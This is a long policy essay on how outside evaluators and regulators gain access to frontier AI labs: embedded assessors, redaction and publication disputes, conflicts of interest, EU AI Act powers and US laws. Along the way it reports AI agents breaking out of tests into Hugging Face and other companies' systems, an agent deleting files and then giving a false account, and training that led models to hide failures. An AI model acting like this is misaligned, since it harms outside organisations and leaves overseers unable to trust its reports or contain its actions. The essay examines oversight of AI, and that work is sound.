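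| Main limit | Architecture and test code visible | Too slow for large models | Open model; vendor's account | Google ran the cloud, vouched for the enclave and kept some code hidden |

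## Evaluators working inside the labs, and who controls what they publish

Instead of relying on protected hardware, a developer can vet a few outsiders and have them work in its offices on its own computers, much as its employees do. These embedded evaluators don't need a copy of the weights, but they see a lot that the company normally shows only to its staff.

If an AI agent inside the company deleted someone's files and then wrote a false account of what happened, a remote tester who heard about it could try to provoke similar behaviour with prompts. An embedded evaluator could read the record of the original run, interview the engineer who noticed the problem, and find out whether training had rewarded similar lies. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and have AI classifiers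 search the training data for similar cases. A more thorough investigation would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

Interviews with employees help because an outsider often doesn't know which records to ask for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots". Internal messages can do the same. If an engineer complained in June that a safety test was broken and the company called the test reliable in July, an evaluator who could read both statements would know what to ask next.

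### METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of cybersecurity tests and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's short account. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR.

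Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in total, as they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts on the third visit. Allowing for overlap, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, so a review that ended after the second visit would have covered only 22% of them.

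The transcripts included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and gave examples of agents that did so despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. A remote tester could not have established this by questioning the model afterwards.

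OpenAI limited the review in several ways. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated the incident itself. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

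The agreement let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 extracts of the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

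Lack of time limited the investigation as much as secrecy did. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that took a while to catch.

METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An evaluator that refused free model use on principle would have to raise that money elsewhere or read far less.

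Wijk and colleagues also admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but no redaction rule can solve the problem, because readers can allow for a passage they are told is missing but not for a sentence that was softened.

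### The promises of September 2026

The month after the review appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models. He promised to embed independent evaluators in his company and said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

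OpenAI then published seven principles for outside assessments, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". One of its four measures is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord doesn't specify what the evaluator should see, how long the work should last or who may publish the results, so a company could comply by hiring a consultancy to read its safety policies for a week.

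In mid-September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and Accenture helps promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

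Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The signatories ask for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. They also say that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the lab they assess, a condition that Accenture, Faculty's parent company, doesn't appear to meet. Even if Faculty's staff are scrupulous, a harsh report from them could cost Accenture sales.

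### The dispute over publication

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, despite the earlier promise of editorial independence. Its two main sources, both unnamed, said that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control as of 5 October. Another source said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

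The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. According to one source, the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

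These replies narrow the dispute but don't settle it. Anthropic confirms that it wants approval rights over some evaluators, and the lowest of the three access tiers it announced that month includes such rights. OpenAI's reply depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract between a lab and an evaluator that forbids publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" means anything the public doesn't yet know, as it did in the August review, it covers every new finding, and the company can remove a conclusion without claiming a right to approve the report.

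Another source told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can include what labs consider crucial intellectual property. For example, a description of how a company rewards its agents in training could explain why the agents cheat, but it could also help a competitor copy the method.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A company spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that the three had violated "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

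OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Both could be partly right, since an employee trying to help evaluators might have shared more than company policy allowed. An outsider would need to know what the three shared, and what the policy said about it, to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He is describing private conversations, and he has a grievance against the company. But even without proof that OpenAI punishes such contact, uncertainty about what is allowed is enough to keep employees from telling an evaluator about a broken safety test. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators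 would remove much of that uncertainty.

### What OpenAI offered in November

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. The table draws on Mother Jones, IT Pro and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo at length. A dash means these sources give no duration.

| Assessor | Task | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
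| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview and may withhold information |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | – | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Pre-approved models, documents and staff; no public results on models used only inside the company |
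| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | – | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious projects. METR, for example, can set its own priorities within the training run it was given. But the assessors have much less access than Altman had promised. Von Arx pointed out that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. METR had said in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

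thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for safety claims.

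Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company under investigation the final say over so much of it. This is a fair objection to the list of interviewees but a less convincing one to having any limits, because even a financial auditor agrees on a scope with the client before starting work.

Apollo's publication terms are better than the limits on its access might suggest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo's two planned reports will be the first real test of these terms. If its four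 months of work began in mid-November, they will end around mid-March 2027.

### Money and personal ties

Whoever pays an embedded evaluator can influence the findings without editing the report. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly because, it says, the work is urgent and there is no established funding system. It would prefer pooled or government money in the long run. Speaking to CNBC, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor who published an unfavourable report would stop getting work.

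METR avoids taking fees, and donors committed about $71 million to it in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. This makes it less dependent on any one lab's money, but it still needs access to the labs' models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR says that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Working without pay also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator controls what is published. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final version.

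Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR works in the same research centre as some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with lab employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, says that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with a connection might leave nobody competent to do the work.

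Several evaluators have therefore adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for disclosing test conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, used it to report that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra, but that it received only four. The standard's suggested period is 20.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's conflict rules have many gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators have to disclose ownership by a competitor, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the standard, is also head of governance at Transluce, one of the assessors OpenAI chose.

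Evaluators could close most of these gaps with longer disclosure forms that list every job, contract and offer from the past few years, and every large donor's holdings. Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is harder to address, because a company can reward or punish an evaluator by deciding whether to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made the same point to Reuters, saying evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

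An evaluator sometimes stands to gain more from a lab than another contract. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but few people would consider a company an auditor if the lab it assesses might buy it.

### Which restrictions protect secrets

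Nearly every restriction under discussion has an honest purpose, and most could also spare a company embarrassment. One way to tell which purpose a restriction is serving is to ask whether the company would also apply it to good news. If OpenAI would let an assessor quote a model's reasoning to show that the model refused to cheat, the company can't easily claim that a similar extract showing the model cheating is a trade secret.

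| Restriction | What it legitimately protects | How it could protect reputation | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction of all non-public information | Training methods; unfixed security flaws | Removes any new finding | A short list of permitted grounds |
| Approval of the whole report | The same secrets; factual accuracy | Lets the company soften or block conclusions | A check for errors and listed secrets only |
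| Employees who watch evaluators | Files and conversations outside the agreed scope | Makes staff less frank | Escorts in sensitive areas; private interviews |
| No simultaneous work at a rival | Methods that an evaluator could carry in her head | Shrinks the pool of critics and ties them to one client | Separate staff for each lab; a waiting period |
| A list of approved interviewees | Unrelated projects | Lets the company pick its witnesses | The evaluator chooses; the company must give a reason to object |
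| Confirmation of what staff say | Accuracy, since an employee may be wrong | Lets the company deny an awkward fact | The evaluator may publish the refusal, as Apollo can |
| A delay before publication | Customers, while the company fixes a flaw | Keeps bad news until after a launch | A fixed maximum, with earlier release once the fix is ready |
| No results on internal models | The existence and abilities of unreleased models | Hides problems in models that the public can't test | The finding without the model's name or scores |

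The limit on working for rivals is the restriction most plausibly meant to protect secrets. An evaluator who learns a training method at one lab could use it at another, and editing her report wouldn't prevent that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool-off periods" among its protocols, which address this risk better than control over publication does. But a ban that covered whole organisations would be damaging. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it had to choose between them, one company would lose an evaluator that can compare its practices with a competitor's.

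Labs have the weakest case for requiring approval of the whole report. A company can remove secrets from the text, so a right to reject the rest mainly protects something other than secrets. Anthropic's argument that new evaluators may misunderstand its models is a reason to let it publish corrections alongside the report.

Apollo must involve OpenAI when an unlisted employee contacts it, and this rule also protects the company's reputation more than its secrets. The assessors already have to keep confidential information out of their reports, so the rule's added effect is to stop the employee from raising a concern privately. After the dismissals in October, that is likely to discourage employees from contacting Apollo.

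### A fair redaction rule

A fair rule would let a company remove secrets without letting it change what the evaluator concludes. Most of its parts already appear in one agreement or another:

1. The contract lists the permitted grounds, such as training methods that rivals could copy, unfixed security flaws, instructions for causing harm and people's private data. "Non-public" is not a ground.
2. The company requests each redaction separately and gives the ground for it. It can't remove a conclusion, a statement of what the evaluator was unable to check, or a description of the terms.
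3. The evaluator marks every redaction in the published text, names the ground and says how much it weakens the evidence. The August review did part of this in its opening statement.
4. The company answers by a fixed date, after which the evaluator may publish. A security flaw can justify a longer delay, but not an open-ended one. Independent researchers commonly accept 90 days.
5. Someone whom neither side employs settles disagreements after reading the unredacted text.
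6. The company doesn't shorten, narrow or end an evaluator's access because of what she found.

Suppose an evaluator writes that a certain reward method led a model to hide failed attempts in 3% of two million training tasks. The company could reasonably remove the description of the method and the number of tasks, because those details would show rivals how it trains its models. Readers would still learn that training led the model to hide failures in 3% of the tasks examined. If the company also wanted to remove the 3%, the person settling disputes could ask how that figure would help a competitor.

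Such a rule would probably still allow some version of the thirty-extract limit in the Hugging Face review, because a rival can use a model's raw reasoning to train an imitation. But a hundred short extracts from more than a thousand very long transcripts would be of little use for that, so OpenAI would have to explain why raising the limit from thirty to a hundred would be unsafe. The evaluators should at least choose which thirty to print.

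The fifth and sixth parts are the hardest to secure by contract. OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for disputes, but a company that picks its evaluators can also influence who settles its disputes with them, and it can always say that it ended an engagement for lack of staff or time. A contract that covered several models in advance would help, since an evaluator who was already guaranteed access to the next two releases would have less to fear from criticising the current one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the balance of power will change only when the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they should be.

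## What regulators can compel labs to show

An evaluator working inside a lab sees only what the lab agrees to show her, whereas a regulator with legal power can demand material and fine a company that refuses to provide it. But once officials can access a model or its training records, keeping them secure also depends on the regulator's own computers and staff.

The European Union's AI Act rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office.

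### Documents first, then the model

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may request the documents a developer must keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If the answers aren't enough, under Article 92 the AI Office may evaluate the model, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 outside experts.

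Article 92 mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission spelled out what that could mean in *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026. Its list includes:

- the model weights;
- the source code;
- the servers that host the model;
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it;
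- every level of access that the developer's employees have, and possibly more.

On paper, this exceeds AL3, the deepest of the three access levels for outside evaluators, because AL3 doesn't include the weights. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so officials who only wanted to check a safety filter would struggle to justify asking for the weights.

The regulation does not specify whether "access to model weights" means a session on the developer's servers or a file sent to the Commission, which must set the technical means in each decision. A session would resemble the remote access that many developers already offer. Sending a file would create a second copy that thieves could target, as happened when Meta sent LLaMA to researchers.

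Two of the rules could weaken a developer's security. One bars developers from imposing technical limits that "materially impede" the evaluation. A cap on outgoing data, which RAND recommends to guard against theft, could slow an analysis of the model's activations, and the developer and evaluators might then disagree about whether the cap was a precaution or an obstruction.

The Commission may also require the developer to stop logging what Commission officials do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. That would protect the test questions, but session logs are among the RUSI study's main controls against model theft. Without them, the developer might not notice if a spy stole an official's login. It would be safer for the developer to keep recording how much data leaves and for the Commission to hold an encrypted record of the queries.

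Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or gives incorrect or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the EU market before it finishes investigating if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the law.

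### The two halves of the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign at all. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

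Signatories to the safety and security chapter commit to protecting their unreleased models and to giving outside evaluators access to them. Each commitment is reasonable, but a company can find it hard to keep both.

| Security commitment | Commitment to outside evaluators | Where they pull apart |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise only the people and software that need to reach the weights | Provide appropriate access to the model | Deep tests add people and software |
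| Check the background of anyone who might reach the weights | Allow at least 20 business days for most serious risks | Vetting can use up the time before a release |
| Harden interfaces, for example by limiting how fast data comes out | Provide enough access for a rigorous test | Activations are bulky |
| Monitor systems for intruders | Don't store or analyse evaluators' queries and results without their permission | A thief's queries may look like an evaluator's |

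The Code mostly lets the company decide how to balance security against outside testing. Evaluators qualify only if they have appropriate security protocols, and a company that searches early and still finds nobody qualified is excused from outside testing. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. A company with a strict security team could therefore have no outside testers and still comply with the Code. The Commission could largely prevent this by stating what protocols an evaluator needs for each level of access. Small organisations would then know what to put in place, and developers couldn't tighten the requirements after an organisation applied.

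The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, has described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. The Act itself requires developers to evaluate their models and try to make them fail, but the detailed commitment to use outsiders is in the Code. Meta could therefore argue that good internal tests are enough.

### What the Commission has asked so far

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already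 received them.

The Commission sent two sets of questions. The first, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The second covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, how they use independent evaluators, and how they monitor a model once it is on sale. The Commission hasn't named the recipients of the second set, but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers with whom it was already in close contact.

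The Commission can compare companies' answers on security and outside testing because it put both in one set of questions. If a company describes excellent protection for its weights but has let no outside evaluators in, officials can ask whether that protection is the reason. The public may not learn the answer, since a Commission spokesman declined to say what the companies had told regulators.

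The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company can ignore a simple request about certain AI *systems*, though a misleading reply can bring a fine. Article 91, which covers *models*, has no such exception, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply.

The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission found the information the companies had volunteered insufficient. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Virkkunen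 told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press.

She also said that other companies had had incidents. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), yet the November questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

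As of early December, the Commission was not known to have used Article 92 to evaluate a model and had announced no fines under the Act's rules for these models. Its broadest powers of access are therefore untested, and a developer might still challenge them in court, for example by arguing that the Act mentions source code but not weights.

### Where the EU's power stops

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model before it goes on the market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt that it applies to the summer's incidents. Four EU lawmakers warn that the gap leaves Europeans "unprotected". But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can act from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's market (The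 New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

On that reading, the Commission could investigate an internal model after it had attacked a European company, but might have no power over one that hadn't yet caused harm. A lab could then keep its most valuable model outside the regulator's authority as long as only its own staff used it.

Other governments can also block a regulator's access to a model. In the spring, Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory where necessary once the August powers took effect, according to Agence Europe. But the EU's long wait for Anthropic's Mythos was partly due to American export orders, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. If Washington forbade a company to share a model and Brussels demanded access, the company would have to disobey one of them. The Commission could fine the company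 for refusing, but officials still wouldn't have access to the model.

The AI Office is also limited by its staff. AFP reported that it had about 125 people, and The Next Web counted 36 in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. That unit covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, an average of nine people for each. The Commission was hiring 38 more people for the AI Office as its new powers began, according to Fortune (2026). A small unit can read documents from a dozen developers, but it will probably need outside experts for a white-box evaluation.

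Those experts may be hard to find. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts with developers in at least the previous 12 months. Apollo, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, might therefore have to explain its contracts with them. The rule doesn't automatically exclude such evaluators, which is sensible because the people who know how to test a frontier model have mostly learned by working with the companies that build them.

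### What happens to the secrets

Article 78 requires officials and experts to keep what they learn confidential. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it once they no longer need it.

If the Commission opens proceedings against a developer, it decides what counts as a secret. It can make the company justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version with the secrets blacked out and describe what is missing. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also disclose a real business secret when there is an overriding public interest, after giving the company a week to object. This is much closer to a fair redaction rule than most contracts between labs and evaluators, because the company has to give reasons and the Commission makes the final decision.

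However, none of the four articles requires the Commission to publish its evaluation findings. Officials could confirm that a model hides its intentions and agree on a fix with the developer without ever telling anyone else. A short public summary of each evaluation, with the model's name, the access officials received and the main conclusion, would reveal few of the developer's secrets.

### American laws and bills

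The US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary agreements to test models and the voluntary White House accord, though some states have gone further.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Governor Kathy Hochul described it when she signed it in December 2025, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and publish annual reports. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, far below the EU's maximum for a large company. Developers can withhold trade secrets from the public version of their protocols. The law mainly requires disclosure, so it does little to help an evaluator who wants to read a model's activations.

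In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit can uncover what a company would leave out of its own account. How much it uncovers depends on the auditor's access, but an auditor with deep access would be another target for thieves.

Two California proposals deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm, and the organisations would have reported combined results to the state each year. That protection gives developers a reason to let outsiders examine their models without a threat of fines, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports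 of misconduct. Such a register could be a convenient way to require a minimum level of security from auditors.

States can't grant federal security clearances, so their auditors may be unable to examine a model for information about nuclear weapons. Congress could solve that problem, for example by adding a provision to the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in July 2026.

### The example of bank examiners

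American bank supervision is an example of letting officials see almost everything while telling the public little. Teams of examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) monitor the largest banks all year. They can read internal reports, question managers and order banks to fix problems they find. Their ratings and most of their findings are confidential, and the banks may not publish them. The public usually hears only about formal orders.

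| | EU evaluation | New York's RAISE Act | US bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | AI Office or appointed experts | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Resident examiners |
| At what | Potentially weights, code, servers and employee-level access | Safety protocols and incident reports | Nearly all the bank's affairs |
| Confidentiality | Trade secrets protected; the Commission can overrule a claim in proceedings | Developers can redact trade secrets | Examiners' findings belong to the regulator |
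| What the public sees | No duty to publish findings | Redacted protocols; annual reports | Mainly formal orders |

This arrangement solves several problems that embedded AI evaluators face. Examiners don't need an invitation to return, so they can criticise a bank without losing access to it. Because they see several banks, they can tell when one is unusually careless. Managers can hand over an embarrassing document without expecting the press to report it.

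Silicon Valley Bank shows the drawback of keeping supervisors' warnings confidential. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Most depositors learned of them only after the collapse. Until then, nobody outside the bank and its supervisors could ask why the bank hadn't dealt with the warnings or why supervisors hadn't pushed harder.

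Secrecy is easier to justify in banking than in AI. If a regulator announced that a bank was weak, customers might withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. An unfavorable safety report on an AI model might reduce the developer's sales, but it wouldn't make the model more dangerous unless it described a flaw that attackers could use. An AI regulator could therefore have the same kind of access as bank examiners and still publish its conclusions, withholding only the details of unfixed flaws and real trade secrets.

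### The security of the regulator

Bank supervisors have also suffered breaches. In April 2025, the OCC told Congress that intruders had accessed its emails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. Some large banks reportedly cut back on the information they sent to the agency electronically. An AI developer might do the same after a breach at its regulator, and officials would then lose access to information because of their own security failure.

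The EU has no specific security standard for an agency that handles frontier models. Article 78 requires authorities to take "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has security protocols or access to them, but it doesn't have to find that the expert meets any particular level, such as RAND's SL3. It can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. General cybersecurity laws bind EU institutions and American federal agencies, but they weren't written to protect model weights from foreign intelligence services.

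In May 2026, a journalist asked how the Commission would protect a model it was allowed to test. Regnier replied only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission has since said it is building its own secure test environments (etailment's *EU-Kommission*, 2026), but has published few details.

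The EU also collects many secrets in one place. Developers must submit their safety frameworks, model reports and accounts of serious incidents through a platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission. A spy could use these documents together to learn which company has the weakest safeguards, even though they don't contain model weights. Article 78 also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, which would give attackers more targets.

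The simplest standard would let a regulator or appointed auditor keep a developer's material only on systems at least as secure as those the developer must use for it. An agency that couldn't meet this standard would work at the developer's site, as bank examiners do, and take away only its findings. Few agencies could meet SL3 today, and hardly any could meet SL4, so officials would do nearly all white-box testing on the developer's premises.

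Testing a model in the developer's own building would protect the weights, but the developer could watch what the officials do there. The law would have to forbid the developer from reading the officials' questions, and technicians would have to find a way to enforce the ban. Someone outside the agency should also check the agency's security, because developers have as much reason to doubt a regulator's assurances about its systems as regulators have to doubt theirs.
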